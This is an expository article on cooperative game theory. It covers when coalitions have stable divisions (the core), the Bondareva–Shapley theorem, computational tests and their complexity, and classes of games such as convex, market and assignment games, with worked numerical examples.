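Whether gamma or delta is more demanding depends on how mergers affect outsiders. When two countries agree to cut, the third benefits. Chander calls this a positive externality and proves that if every merger either benefits outsiders or leaves them unaffected, any division that is stable under delta is also stable under gamma. The reverse holds when mergers never benefit outsiders. In one of Chander's examples, three players earn 15 together, and any pair earns 9, leaving the third player with 1. If all three act alone, they earn 2, 2 and 9. Under delta, each single player is worth 1, and (5, 5, 5) is stable. Under gamma, player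 3 alone is worth 9, and so are players 1 and 2 as a pair. These add up to 18, more than the 15 available, so no division is stable.

A leaving group may not know how the outsiders will regroup. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) describes two extremes, in which the leavers expect the regrouping that harms them most or the one that helps them most. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let the leavers assign a probability to each possible grouping and define the group's worth as its expected payoff. Two outsiders can form 2 groupings, but ten can form 115,975, so these beliefs may be no more than a rule of thumb.

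Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that, for three identical players who benefit when others merge, the equal division is stable if a single player thinks it unlikely enough that the other two will stay together after it leaves. In the emissions game, a country that leaves alone expects 4p, where p is the probability it assigns to the other two staying together. This is no more than the 3 it gets now as long as p is at most three quarters. If all three countries put p above three quarters, their claims add up to more than 9 and no division is stable.

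Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extend the result to larger games by assuming that a group gives less weight to large outside groups as the number of players grows. They justify this on the grounds that many outsiders are hard to coordinate. The assumption is strong because their formal condition requires the group's expected worth to fall at least as fast as an equal share of a fixed total. They need this inequality to prove that stability with n players implies stability with n + 1.

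### Cooperation among distant agents

The choice of assumption matters even when the parties cannot communicate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect one another. Each agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too. The agents can promote each other's goals where they are, but they cannot make payments. A group therefore blocks an outcome only if it can give all its members more.

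In one of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can each give 3 to themselves, 2.5 to each of players 1 and 2, or 2 to each of the three players. Player 3 can give itself 3 or give 0.5 to each of the other two. Without cooperation, each player gives itself 3, so the payoffs are (3, 3, 3).

The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over the outcome without cooperation. In this game, players 1 and 2 help all three players with probability two thirds and only each other with probability one third, while player 3 keeps its 3. The payoffs are about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), so the largest gain goes to player 3, who can do little for the others. Players 1 and 2 can block this outcome by helping only each other, which gives them 5 each whatever player 3 does. A stable outcome exists, since the alpha-core contains (5, 5, 3), but the bargaining solution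 does not select it.

Treutlein proves that the alpha-core is never empty when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the players, as in this example. The proof also covers a stricter version without outright threats. In that version, outsiders may form any groups, but each group must choose an outcome that it could not improve for one member without hurting another. The leaving group expects the worst of these responses.

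The guarantee no longer holds if the leavers expect everyone else to go back to acting selfishly. In another of Treutlein's examples, the selfish choices of players 1 and 2 help player 3, and the payoffs without cooperation are (5, 5, 15). Players 1 and 2 can raise their payoffs to 8 each by pursuing a shared goal, but player 3 then gets only 5. If player 3 assumes the other two would act separately, it claims 15, while they claim 8 each. No outcome gives all three what they claim, so this core is empty. Player 3 claims too much because it ignores the others' reason to cooperate. Under alpha, player 3 can be sure of only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is stable.

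### When strong Nash equilibrium and the core agree

Strong Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed, so a country that stops cutting emissions would get 4 instead of 3. The agreement to cut is therefore not a strong Nash equilibrium, even though (3, 3, 3) is in the core under gamma. Strong Nash equilibrium and the core are more alike when players can make payments that depend on the outcome and can react when others change their strategies.

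*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) studies a vote with both features. Players first promise one another payments that depend on which option wins, then vote. In Kavner's version of strong Nash equilibrium, players outside a deviating group keep their promises but vote again according to their new payoffs. Under a consensus rule, an option wins only if everyone ranks it first. Otherwise, a default option wins.

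In one example, five players get (4, 1, 3, 2, 3) from the default and (2, 1, 2, 1, 11) from the alternative. The alternative has the higher total, 17 against 13, but players 1, 3 and 4 would get less from it. Player 5 can pay them 2, 1 and 1 respectively if the alternative wins, which makes the payoffs (4, 1, 3, 2, 7). Nobody then prefers the default, and Kavner shows that this arrangement is an equilibrium.

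The same payoffs are in the core. Any outsider can veto the alternative, so a group that leaves can guarantee its members only their default payoffs. A division of the 17 is therefore stable if every player gets at least their default payoff. Kavner proves that under consensus an equilibrium of this kind always exists and always selects an option with the highest total. Kavner also says that strong Nash equilibrium coincides with a form of core stability, but offers this as an interpretation, not a theorem.

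Some divisions in the core are not stable in Kavner's model. Suppose player 5 promised player 1 an extra unit, making the payoffs (5, 1, 3, 2, 6). This division is also in the core, but player 5 could withdraw half of the extra unit and player 1 would still vote for the alternative. The core is defined as if agreed payments were binding, whereas in Kavner's model the payer can revise them before the vote.

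The match also depends on letting the others vote again. In Kavner's two-player counterexample, the alternative gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 0, while the default gives them 0 and 1. The division (2, 1) is in the core, and player 1 can achieve it by paying player 2 one unit. But if player 2's vote stays fixed, player 1 can cancel the payment and still get the alternative. Player 2 would then prefer to vote for the default. Kavner shows that under this assumption no set of votes and payments is an equilibrium, even though the core is not empty.

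## Testing whether a stable division exists

Once every group has a worth, a coalition's strong stability can be tested by calculation. The test finds the smallest total that would give every smaller group at least its worth, then compares that total with what the coalition earns.

### The smallest total that satisfies every group

Finding the smallest total is a linear program, a problem in which one minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. Here the unknowns are the members' payoffs:

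- minimise x(S)
- subject to x(T) ≥ v(T) for every group T inside S, other than S itself

S is strongly stable exactly when the minimum, m, is no greater than v(S). If v(S) is less than m, the coalition does not earn enough to satisfy every group, so no stable division exists. If v(S) is at least m, the members can start from payoffs that satisfy every group and add up to m, then give anything left over to one member. No group receives less as a result, so the division is stable.

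In the hospital game, each hospital must save at least 0 and each pair at least 5, in millions of dollars:

- x_1 + x_2 ≥ 5
- x_1 + x_3 ≥ 5
- x_2 + x_3 ≥ 5

Adding the three pair conditions counts each hospital twice, so 2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) ≥ 15 and the total must be at least 7.5. Giving each hospital 2.5 meets every condition and totals exactly 7.5, so m = 7.5. The hospitals save only 6 together, so they fail the test. Ray shows more generally that if any two of three players can earn a together and a single player earns nothing, all three together must earn at least 1.5a to pass.

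For a stable division to exist, the larger X-ray machine would have to cost at most $7.5 million instead of $9 million. Three standard machines cost $15 million, so at that price the hospitals would save $7.5 million, and only equal shares would be stable. Each hospital belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares would add up to $15 million. Each pair needs at least $5 million, so each would get exactly that, leaving $2.5 million for the remaining hospital.

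At a price of $7 million, the hospitals would save $8 million. Each pair must still get at least $5 million, so no hospital can get more than $3 million. Any two hospitals then get at most $6 million together, which leaves at least $2 million for the third. Any division of the $8 million that gives each hospital between $2 million and $3 million is stable.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Adding the pair conditions and halving the result is the same as giving each condition a weight of one half. This works because each hospital belongs to two pairs, so the weights on its pairs add up to 1. A balanced collection is a set of groups with positive weights such that, for each member, the weights on the groups containing it add up to 1. The symbol λ_T denotes the weight on group T.

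The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a coalition S of two or more members is strongly stable if and only if

Σ λ_T v(T) ≤ v(S)

for every balanced collection of groups inside S, where the sum runs over the groups in the collection. Olga Bondareva published the theorem in Russian in 1963. Lloyd Shapley found it independently and published it in 1967.

One direction of the proof needs only addition. Suppose x satisfies every smaller group. Multiply each group's condition by its weight and add the results:

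Σ λ_T v(T) ≤ Σ λ_T x(T) = x(S).

The equality holds because each member's payoff appears once for every group containing that member, and the weights on those groups add up to 1. Every balanced collection therefore sets a minimum for the total. If one of these minimums is greater than v(S), no stable division exists.

The other direction requires showing that the best of these minimums is as high as m. Finding the best one is itself a linear program:

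- maximise Σ λ_T v(T)
- subject to the weights on the groups containing each member adding up to 1, with no weight negative

This program is the dual of the original one. If a linear program has an optimal solution, its dual has one too, and the two optimal values are equal (the duality theorem of linear programming). The original program has an optimal solution because large enough payoffs satisfy every group and the total cannot fall below the sum of what the members could earn alone. The highest value of Σ λ_T v(T) is therefore m. If no balanced collection gives more than v(S), then m ≤ v(S) and a stable division exists.

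Ray proves this direction geometrically, treating each game as a point whose coordinates are the worths of its groups. The games with a non-empty core form a convex set, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a straight line, separates any game outside the set from it. The hyperplane's coefficients, suitably scaled, are balancing weights whose condition the game violates.

### Weights as shares of time

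The weights can be read as shares of time. Suppose each member has one year to spend, and group T uses a fraction λ_T of each of its members' years to earn λ_T v(T). The collection is balanced if the groups use up every member's year. Each hospital can spend half its year with one partner and half with the other, so the three pairs earn 3 × ½ × 5 = 7.5. The coalition is strongly stable exactly when no such part-time arrangement earns more than all the members would earn by working together full time. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli (2024), in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*, call the weighted sum Σ λ_T v(T) the efficiency of the collection.

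The hospitals could not follow this arrangement as a timetable. If hospital 1 shares a machine with hospital 2 from January to June and with hospital 3 from July to December, hospital 2 is free only in the second half of the year and hospital 3 only in the first, so those two can never pair up. If each hospital can have only one partner at a time, only one pair can operate at any moment, so rotating partners would save 5 over the year. Saving 7.5 would require each hospital to run two half-size partnerships at once, each saving half as much as a full-size one.

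Because of this gap between 5 and 7.5, comparing the coalition with the best way of splitting it up is not enough. Hospital 1 can threaten to join either hospital 2 or hospital 3. It could carry out only one of these threats, but a division is stable only if neither pair would gain by leaving.

### Minimal balanced collections

Balanced collections can be weighted in infinitely many ways, but checking the minimal ones is enough. A balanced collection is minimal if removing any of its groups leaves a collection that no weights can balance. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, prove that a minimal balanced collection on n players has at most n groups and only one possible set of weights, all ratios of whole numbers.

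*A355042* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the six minimal balanced collections for three players. One contains only the whole coalition, and its condition, v(123) ≤ v(123), always holds. The table applies the other five to the hospitals.

| Groups | Weight on each | Condition | Hospitals |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | v(1) + v(2) + v(3) ≤ v(123) | 0 ≤ 6 |
| 1, 23 | 1 | v(1) + v(23) ≤ v(123) | 5 ≤ 6 |
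| 2, 13 | 1 | v(2) + v(13) ≤ v(123) | 5 ≤ 6 |
| 3, 12 | 1 | v(3) + v(12) ≤ v(123) | 5 ≤ 6 |
| 12, 13, 23 | ½ | ½(v(12) + v(13) + v(23)) ≤ v(123) | 7.5 > 6, fails |

The first four rows split the players into separate groups, each with a weight of 1. The problem shows up only in the row with the three overlapping pairs. In Endriss's game with pairs worth 7, 6 and 5, that row gives a threshold of 9, so the three players have a stable division when they earn 10 together and none when they earn 8.

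Larger balanced collections add no new conditions because they are mixtures of minimal ones. For example, a weight of one half on each single player and one quarter on each pair is balanced for three players. Its weighted sum is the average of two amounts, the total value of the single players and half the total value of the pairs. If neither amount exceeds v(123), their average cannot exceed it.

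The weights in a minimal collection need not be equal. In a four-player example from OEIS, the trio 123 has a weight of two thirds, and the pairs 14, 24 and 34 have one third each. Suppose the trio can earn 6 and each of these pairs can earn 3. The four players together must then earn at least (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 9) = 7 to be strongly stable. Payoffs of (2, 2, 2, 1) give the trio and each pair exactly what they could earn on their own.

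There are finitely many minimal balanced collections, so there are finitely many inequalities to check. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) uses this fact to show that the games with a non-empty core form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. In *Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections*, Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2022) state a sharp version of the theorem, in which every inequality is necessary except the trivial one for the whole coalition. For example, the inequality for the three pairs cannot be dropped, because it is the only one the hospital game violates.

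Ray notes that if a game is superadditive, so that merging groups never reduces the total, one can skip every minimal collection containing two groups with no member in common. For three players, this leaves only the inequality for the three pairs.

### Proving that no division works

A violated inequality is a certificate, or short proof, that no division is stable. Anyone can check it without solving a linear program. For the hospitals, the certificate consists of three pairs, a weight of one half on each, and the fact that 7.5 is greater than 6.

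In *On the closest balanced game*, Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026) give an example of four companies that could earn 100 together and observe that the core is empty. Two groups are enough to show this, because companies 2, 3 and 4 can earn 88 together and company 1 can earn 32 alone, for a total of 120. These companies would earn more by separating, whereas the hospitals have no stable division even though staying together gives them the largest total.

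A certificate of failure needs the worths of at most n groups, so at most 20 for 20 players. Showing that a proposed division is stable can take far more work, because every group has to receive at least its worth. With 20 players, that means checking over a million groups unless the game has some structure that shortens the check.

Garcia-Segador and colleagues also estimated how often randomly generated games have a non-empty core. They drew the worth of each smaller group uniformly from −10 to 10 and set the worth of the whole coalition to 0. About 9.6% of 20,000 three-player games had a non-empty core, compared with about 0.2% of 50,000 four-player games. These rates are a poor guide to real coalitions, which usually form because the members earn more together, and in which the worths of different groups are related. But they do show that non-empty cores become much rarer as players are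 added if the worth of the whole coalition is unrelated to what smaller groups can earn.

### Identical players

The test is much simpler when the worth of a group depends only on its size. Write v(s) for the worth of a group of s players. A coalition of n identical players is strongly stable if and only if

v(n)/n ≥ v(s)/s for every smaller size s.

The condition means that no smaller group has a higher worth per head than the whole group. If it holds, equal division gives each group of size s a total of s × v(n)/n, which is at least v(s), so the division is stable.

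To prove the converse, Ray puts the same weight on every group of size s. Each player belongs to C(n − 1, s − 1) of these groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A weight of 1/C(n − 1, s − 1) on each group therefore balances the collection. There are C(n, s) such groups, so their weighted total is

v(s) × C(n, s)/C(n − 1, s − 1) = v(s) × n/s.

By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, v(n) must be at least this large, which is the per-head condition.

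When the players are identical, only the equal division needs checking, because if any division is stable, the equal one is too. Swapping the payoffs of an unequal stable division among the players produces other stable divisions. The average of all of them is also stable, and it gives everyone the same amount. The three hospitals have no stable division because a pair saves 2.5 each, while all three together save only 2 each.

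The rule can also reject a coalition that earns more than its members could earn in total by splitting up in any way. Suppose that in a four-player coalition, a single player earns 0, any two earn 4 and any three earn 9.

| Group size | Worth | Worth per head | Total needed to match it for four players |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The four players must earn at least 12 together for a stable division to exist. If they earn 11, the coalition is unstable even though they would earn at most 9 in separate groups, with three players together and one alone. An equal division gives each player 2.75, so any three receive 8.25 when they could earn 9 on their own. Putting a weight of one third on each of the four trios gives 4 × 9/3 = 12, which is more than 11, so no other division works either. The smallest outside subsidy that would make the coalition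 stable is 1, the difference between 12 and 11.

### Adding conditions one at a time

A coalition of n players has 2^n − 2 smaller groups, each with its own condition, so a coalition of 20 players has 1,048,574 conditions. A computer can handle a million simple conditions, but someone also has to work out the worth of every group.

Many of these conditions do not affect the answer, so a common approach is to begin with a few and add others only when they are violated. The hospital game shows the steps:

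1. Require only that no hospital saves less than 0. The smallest total is 0, with payoffs of (0, 0, 0).
2. Hospitals 1 and 2 receive 0 but could save 5, so add their condition. The smallest total rises to 5, for example with payoffs of (5, 0, 0).
3. Hospitals 2 and 3 receive 0, so add their condition. The smallest total is still 5, now with payoffs of (0, 5, 0).
4. Hospitals 1 and 3 receive 0, so add their condition. The smallest total rises to 7.5.

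The process can stop here because the minimum total is 7.5, which is more than the 6 available, and adding conditions cannot reduce it. If the total had stayed within 6 and no group had been short, the process would have found a stable division.

In a large game, this approach may need only a small fraction of the conditions. But each step requires finding a violated condition or showing that none remains, which may still mean searching every group unless the game's structure allows a faster search.

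Garcia-Segador and colleagues use a related method that holds the total at v(S) and minimises the sum of squared shortfalls. The shortfall of a group T is v(T) − x(T) if this is positive and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 0 exactly when a stable division exists. Their algorithm, CLOBIS, first fits the payoffs as closely as possible to the worths of all the groups. It then refits them using only the groups that received no more than their worth, and repeats this step until the set of groups stops changing. For the hospitals, it stops at (2, 2, 2) with each pair short by 1, which shows that no stable division exists.

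On random games with 20 players, CLOBIS took about four rounds and 14 seconds on average. A standard solver using a larger formulation of the same problem took about three minutes with only 12 players. CLOBIS occasionally cycles and has to restart from a different set of groups, though this was very rare with six or more players. It still needs the worth of every group.

### Listing the minimal balanced collections

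Another approach is to list all the minimal balanced collections and check their inequalities. Bezalel Peleg published a method for generating the list in 1965, and Laplace Mermoud and colleagues turned it into a computer program. The method starts with the collections for two players and adds one player at a time.

Peleg's method adds a new player p to an existing collection in one of four ways:

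- If some of the groups have weights that add up to 1, p joins all of them.
- If the weights of the chosen groups add up to less than 1, p joins them and also forms a group alone with the remaining weight.
- If p joins some groups but still needs part of another group's weight, that group splits into two versions, one with p and one without.
- If no single collection works, the method combines two collections and chooses a mixture of their weights that gives p a total of exactly 1.

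The last method produces the three pairs that cause trouble for the hospitals. With two players, there are two minimal collections. One consists of the single players 1 and 2, and the other consists of the pair 12. Mixing the collections equally gives each of the groups 1, 2 and 12 a weight of one half. If player 3 then joins each single player, the groups become 13, 23 and 12, and the weights of the groups containing any given player add up to 1.

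The list soon becomes much longer than the linear program's list of conditions. The counts below come from OEIS and include the collection that contains only the whole coalition.

| Players | Conditions in the linear program | Minimal balanced collections |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 62 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 126 | 132,422,036 |

Laplace Mermoud and colleagues reported 201,076 collections for six players, which later work corrected to 200,214. Bludov and Zuev prove that the number of collections approaches 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! as the number of players n grows, and Garcia-Segador and colleagues derived the same formula independently. The formula is inaccurate for small coalitions, giving about 1.7 billion collections for seven players instead of 132 million. For 20 players, it gives roughly 10^96 collections, while the linear program has about a million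 conditions.

Grabisch (2013), in *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs*, therefore considers the theorem more useful for mathematics than for computation, and recommends a linear programming solver for testing a particular game. The list can still be useful for small coalitions because it depends only on the number of players, so someone testing thousands of five-player games can generate the 1,292 collections once and reuse them.

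### How hard the problem is

How hard the test is to compute depends on how the input describes the game. If the input lists the worth of every group, a linear program can give the answer in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. But the input roughly doubles in length with each new player.

Most large games have a shorter description. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* studies superadditive games in which the input lists only groups that gain something new by working together. The worth of any other group is the most it can earn by splitting into listed groups. For example, delivery companies in two distant cities may gain nothing by merging, so the input doesn't need to list the merged group.

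Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether such a game has a non-empty core is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and one that did could be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no such algorithm is known.

The proof uses the same kind of conflict as the hospital game. Suppose there are eight players, a to f plus x and y. Certain trios from a to f can each earn 3. Three other groups can each earn 12: a to f with x, a to f with y, and x with y. If a to f act as one party, then any two of the three parties can earn 12, so all three together need at least 18.

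Players x and y can earn 12, so the other six must earn 6. They can do so only if two of the listed trios cover all six without overlapping. If the listed trios are abc and def, the whole coalition earns 18 and has a stable division, with 1 for each of a to f and 6 each for x and y. If the trios are abc and cde, only one can form at a time, so the whole coalition earns 15 and has no stable division. With many players, deciding whether some of the listed trios cover everyone exactly once is a well-known NP-complete problem.

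The hard part is therefore finding how much the whole coalition can earn. Conitzer and Sandholm show that if the input also gives this number, a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a stable division exists. The program needs constraints only for the listed groups, because if an unlisted group could earn more than it receives, so could at least one of the listed groups it splits into.

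Another short description, used for one well-studied class of games, gives a positive or negative value for each pair of players, and a group earns the sum of the values of its pairs. Twenty players need 190 numbers instead of about a million. Camacho and colleagues cite work by Deng and Papadimitriou showing that even checking whether a given division is stable can be coNP-complete, meaning as hard as proving that an NP-complete problem has no solution. However, Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024) note in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* that a stable division always exists if all the values are positive.

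| What the input gives | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of every group | Does a stable division exist? | Polynomial in the length of the input |
| Worths of groups that create new gains | Does a stable division exist? | NP-complete |
| The same worths and that of the whole coalition | Does a stable division exist? | Polynomial |
| Positive or negative values for pairs | Is a given division stable? | coNP-complete |
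| Travel costs in a game about sharing the cost of a round trip | Does a stable division exist? | NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem |

These results show that no method can quickly test every game in these classes, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. They concern the worst cases, so some large games may still be easy to test.

### Sampling groups

When there are too many groups to check, one can test a random sample of them. Gemp and colleagues describe a method by Yan and Procaccia that solves the linear program using only the sampled groups' conditions. With high probability, the approximation improves as the sample grows.

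A program that includes only a sample of the groups can prove that no stable division exists, but not that one does. Leaving out conditions cannot raise the smallest sufficient total, so if the sampled groups already need more than v(S), no division is stable. If they need v(S) or less, a group outside the sample may still block. For example, sampling only two of the three hospital pairs gives a minimum of 5, which makes the coalition appear stable.

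Gemp and colleagues avoid solving linear programs. Their simplest method starts with equal payoffs and goes through the groups in turn. If a group's total payoff is too low, the method splits the shortfall equally among its members and then adjusts the payoffs to restore the original total.

In Endriss's game with pairs worth 7, 6 and 5 and a total of 10, each player starts with 3.33. Players 1 and 2 are together 0.33 short of the 7 they could get on their own, so each gets an extra 0.17. Taking 0.11 from each of the three players brings the total back to 10 and leaves the pair 0.22 short. The shortfall falls by a third each round, and the payoffs approach the stable division (3.5, 3.5, 3). The method always approaches a stable division if one exists, but failing to find one after many rounds does not prove that none exists.

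Gemp and colleagues tested a more advanced version that looks for the smallest shortfall some group must be left with. They used voting games with 100 players and about 10^30 possible groups, where a group earns 1 if its members have enough votes and 0 otherwise. Across 2,500 random games, their method generally produced smaller estimated shortfalls than Yan and Procaccia's in the same running time. The older method sometimes did better when a group needed about half of the expected total votes to win.

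The estimate of the largest shortfall in each game came from a sample of 50,000 groups, because checking all of them was impossible. A division could therefore look nearly stable even if a group outside the sample had a much stronger reason to leave. This matters more when members search for the most profitable group to leave with than when groups form roughly at random.

### Sampling points in the core

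In October 2025, Camacho and colleagues published a method that samples directions instead of groups. It keeps the condition for every group and uses linear programs to find the corners of the core. Each program uses a random direction, given by a set of weights on the players' payoffs, and finds the stable division with the largest weighted sum. After many programs, the method joins the corners it has found into a solid shape that approximates the core.

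If the hospitals saved $8 million together, their core would be a triangle with corners at (3, 3, 2), (3, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 3). The method would find (3, 3, 2) if hospital 1 had the largest weight and hospital 3 the smallest, and it would find the other corners with other weights. The approximation would be complete once the method had found all three.

Every division in the approximation is stable, because mixing stable divisions gives another stable division. The approximation may leave out some stable divisions, but it approaches the whole core as the number of sampled directions increases. If the core is empty, the first linear program has no solution, so the method also tests whether a stable division exists.

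In tests, the method often covered most of the core without finding most of its corners. In an eight-player game whose core had 1,405 corners, the method used 1,000 random directions to find an average of 543 corners and cover 97% of the core's volume in about two seconds. In a game about dividing museum-pass revenue among 11 museums, using 1,000 directions took about six seconds, whereas listing every corner took around ten hours. These times exclude the final step of joining the corners into a shape.

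A core with few corners can be harder to approximate. In a ten-player game whose core had only 20 corners, 1,000 directions covered about 60% of the volume. Covering 97% took 10,000 directions and more than a minute. Half the corners were easy to find, but few directions led to the others.

The polynomial running time that Camacho and colleagues describe is in the number of sampled directions, for a fixed game. Each linear program still includes conditions for all 2^n − 2 smaller groups, and their largest test had 13 players. The method is therefore most useful when the full linear program is small enough to solve and the members want to know the range of stable divisions available to them.

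## Kinds of game in which a stable division always exists

In some kinds of game, the way members earn their joint payoff guarantees that a stable division exists, so recognising the kind of game can replace the full test.

### Convex games

A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. In symbols, whenever group A lies inside group B and player i belongs to neither,

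v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ≤ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B).

*Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) gives an equivalent condition for convexity: v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) for any two groups A and B. Superadditivity requires this only for groups with no members in common, so every convex game is superadditive.

Suppose a group's worth is the square of its size, so that one player earns 1, two earn 4 and three earn 9. If the players join one at a time, the first adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. Paying each player what they add gives (1, 3, 5), which is stable because no player or pair could earn more by leaving. Players 1 and 2 together receive 4, the same as they could earn as a pair, and the other two pairs receive 6 and 8.

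The same method works in every convex game. Suppose the members of S arrive one at a time, and each receives the increase in worth that their arrival causes. These payments add up to v(S). For any group T inside S, each member of T who arrives joins all the earlier members of T and perhaps other players. By convexity, the newcomer adds at least as much to everyone present as to the earlier members of T alone. The payments to T therefore add up to at least v(T), which is the total its members would add if nobody else came.

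Every order of arrival gives a stable division. Three players can arrive in six orders, which here give the six arrangements of 1, 3 and 5. Oyama proves that the arrival payments are exactly the corners of the core, so every stable division is a weighted average of them. The average of the payments over all orders is the Shapley value, here (3, 3, 3), which is also stable. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that this value lies at the centre of gravity of the corners. Removing players from a convex game leaves a convex game, so every coalition in a convex game is strongly stable.

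Sharing a runway is a typical case. Suppose three airlines need runways that would cost $4 million, $6 million and $9 million, and the longest one can serve them all. An airline that joins a group saves the cost of its own runway or of the longest one the group already needs, whichever is smaller. This saving cannot fall as the group grows, so the game is convex. If the airlines join in order of runway length, shortest first, they pay $4 million, $2 million and $3 million, each covering the extra length it needs.

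In games that are not convex, arrival payments can be unstable even when a stable division exists. If the larger X-ray machine were cheap enough for the three hospitals to save $8 million, stable divisions would exist, but the arrival payments would be $0, $5 million and $3 million. Hospitals 1 and 3 would receive $3 million in total, but could save $5 million without hospital 2. The hospital game becomes convex only when the three save at least $10 million, which requires the larger machine to cost no more than the standard one.

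*A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives a quick test for convexity in superadditive games with three players. A group's gain is what it earns beyond the total its members earn alone. The game is convex if the two largest gains among the pairs add up to no more than the gain from all three joining. In the paper's example, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs 12, 13 and 23 earn 40, 69 and 66. The pairs therefore gain 0, 24 and 31, so the game is convex if all three together gain at least 55, for total earnings of at least 115. A stable division exists when the total is at least 91, and the Shapley value is stable when it is at least 97.

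Convexity is thus a much stronger condition than strong stability. Dehez and Pacini calculate that, if all possible gains for the pairs are equally likely, 30% of the superadditive three-player games with a stable division are convex, and the Shapley value is stable in 64% of the games with a stable division. Mareš proves that when payoffs are not transferable, convexity, suitably defined, still guarantees under a technical condition that the coalition of all players is strongly stable.

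### Market games

In a market game, each trader starts with some goods, and the members of a group pool theirs and redistribute them to create the largest total value. The goods are divisible, traders can pay each other, and each trader's valuation is continuous and concave. With a single good, concavity means that each extra unit is worth no more to the trader than the one before.

Suppose trader 1 owns 6 units of grain, traders 2 and 3 own none, and x units are worth 10x − x² to whoever holds them. The grain is worth 24 in total if trader 1 keeps it all, 42 if trader 1 shares it equally with one other trader, and 48 if all three share it equally. When each holds 2 units, a little more grain is worth 6 per unit to any of them. At a price of 6, trader 1 would sell 2 units to each of the others, and the payoffs would be (40, 4, 4). Trader 1 and either buyer together receive 44, more than the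 42 they could create as a pair.

Shapley and Shubik prove that such prices always lead to a stable division. At these prices, each trader would choose the distribution with the highest total value. Suppose a group T leaves and redistributes its own goods. If its members trade at these prices, none can do better than their original payoff. When we add up the members' results, the payments within T cancel, so the total value T creates is at most x(T).

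Their second proof uses the part-time arrangements behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The hospitals cannot carry out such an arrangement because they cannot buy half a machine, but the traders' goods are divisible. Each trader can hold the weighted average of the bundles they would hold in the various groups, and concavity makes this average bundle worth at least as much as the weighted average of the bundles' values. All the traders together can therefore match the total value of any part-time arrangement.

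Any group of traders is a smaller market, so every coalition in a market game is strongly stable. Shapley and Shubik call games with this property totally balanced and prove that every totally balanced game is also a market game. Their proof treats each player's time as a good. The value of a bundle of time is the most that the players could earn by dividing it among the groups they belong to. If every coalition is strongly stable, its members can't earn more by splitting their time among smaller groups than by all working together full time, so each group is worth the same in this market as in the original game.

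For other games, the same construction raises some of the worths, and Shapley and Shubik call the result the cover of the game. In the hospital game, the cover raises the joint saving from 6 to 7.5. In their four-player game, the four players together have a stable division but the trio 123 does not. The cover raises the trio's worth from 1 to 1.5. This doesn't change the core, because every division in the core already gives each pair in the trio at least 1, and therefore gives the trio at least 1.5.

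Several other models lead to exactly the same class. *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games* (Apartsin and Holzman, 2003) lists games in which players pool inputs for production at fixed proportions and prices, and flow games, in which players own the links of a network. Endriss's oil network is a flow game. A stable division comes from the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal would stop the flow. Each owner is paid for the capacity of their pipes in that set. The set's capacity equals the maximum flow, so the payments use up exactly the total. Any group's oil has to pass through its own pipes in the set, so no group can pump more than it receives.

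The coalitions' worths alone do not determine which stable division a market would produce. Shapley and Shubik prove in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* that the same game can come from a market whose competitive prices can lead to any division in the core, or from one whose prices lead to only a single division, which can be any division in the core.

### Assignment games

Houses and other indivisible goods fall outside the standard market model, but a stable division still exists if each seller has one item and each buyer wants one. Shapley and Shubik analyse this case in *The Assignment Game I*. If a buyer values a house at $26,000 and its owner values it at $18,000, a sale creates a gain of $8,000 at any price. The worth of a group is the largest total gain from pairing its buyers with its sellers. The table gives the gains in one of their examples.

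| Gain from a sale ($000) | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seller 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Seller 2 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Seller 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The best pairing matches seller 1 with buyer 2, seller 2 with buyer 3, and seller 3 with buyer 1, for a total of 8 + 6 + 2 = 16. It leaves out the largest single gain, 9, because any pairing that includes it totals at most 14.

Shapley and Shubik prove that a stable division always exists by showing that part-time pairings cannot beat the best full-time one. Suppose every trader divides their time equally between two partners. The partnerships form closed rings in which buyers and sellers alternate, so each ring has an even number of pairs. Taking every other pair gives one full-time pairing, and the remaining pairs give another. The part-time arrangement earns the average of the two, so one of them must earn at least as much. Three hospitals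 form a ring of three pairs, which cannot be split this way.

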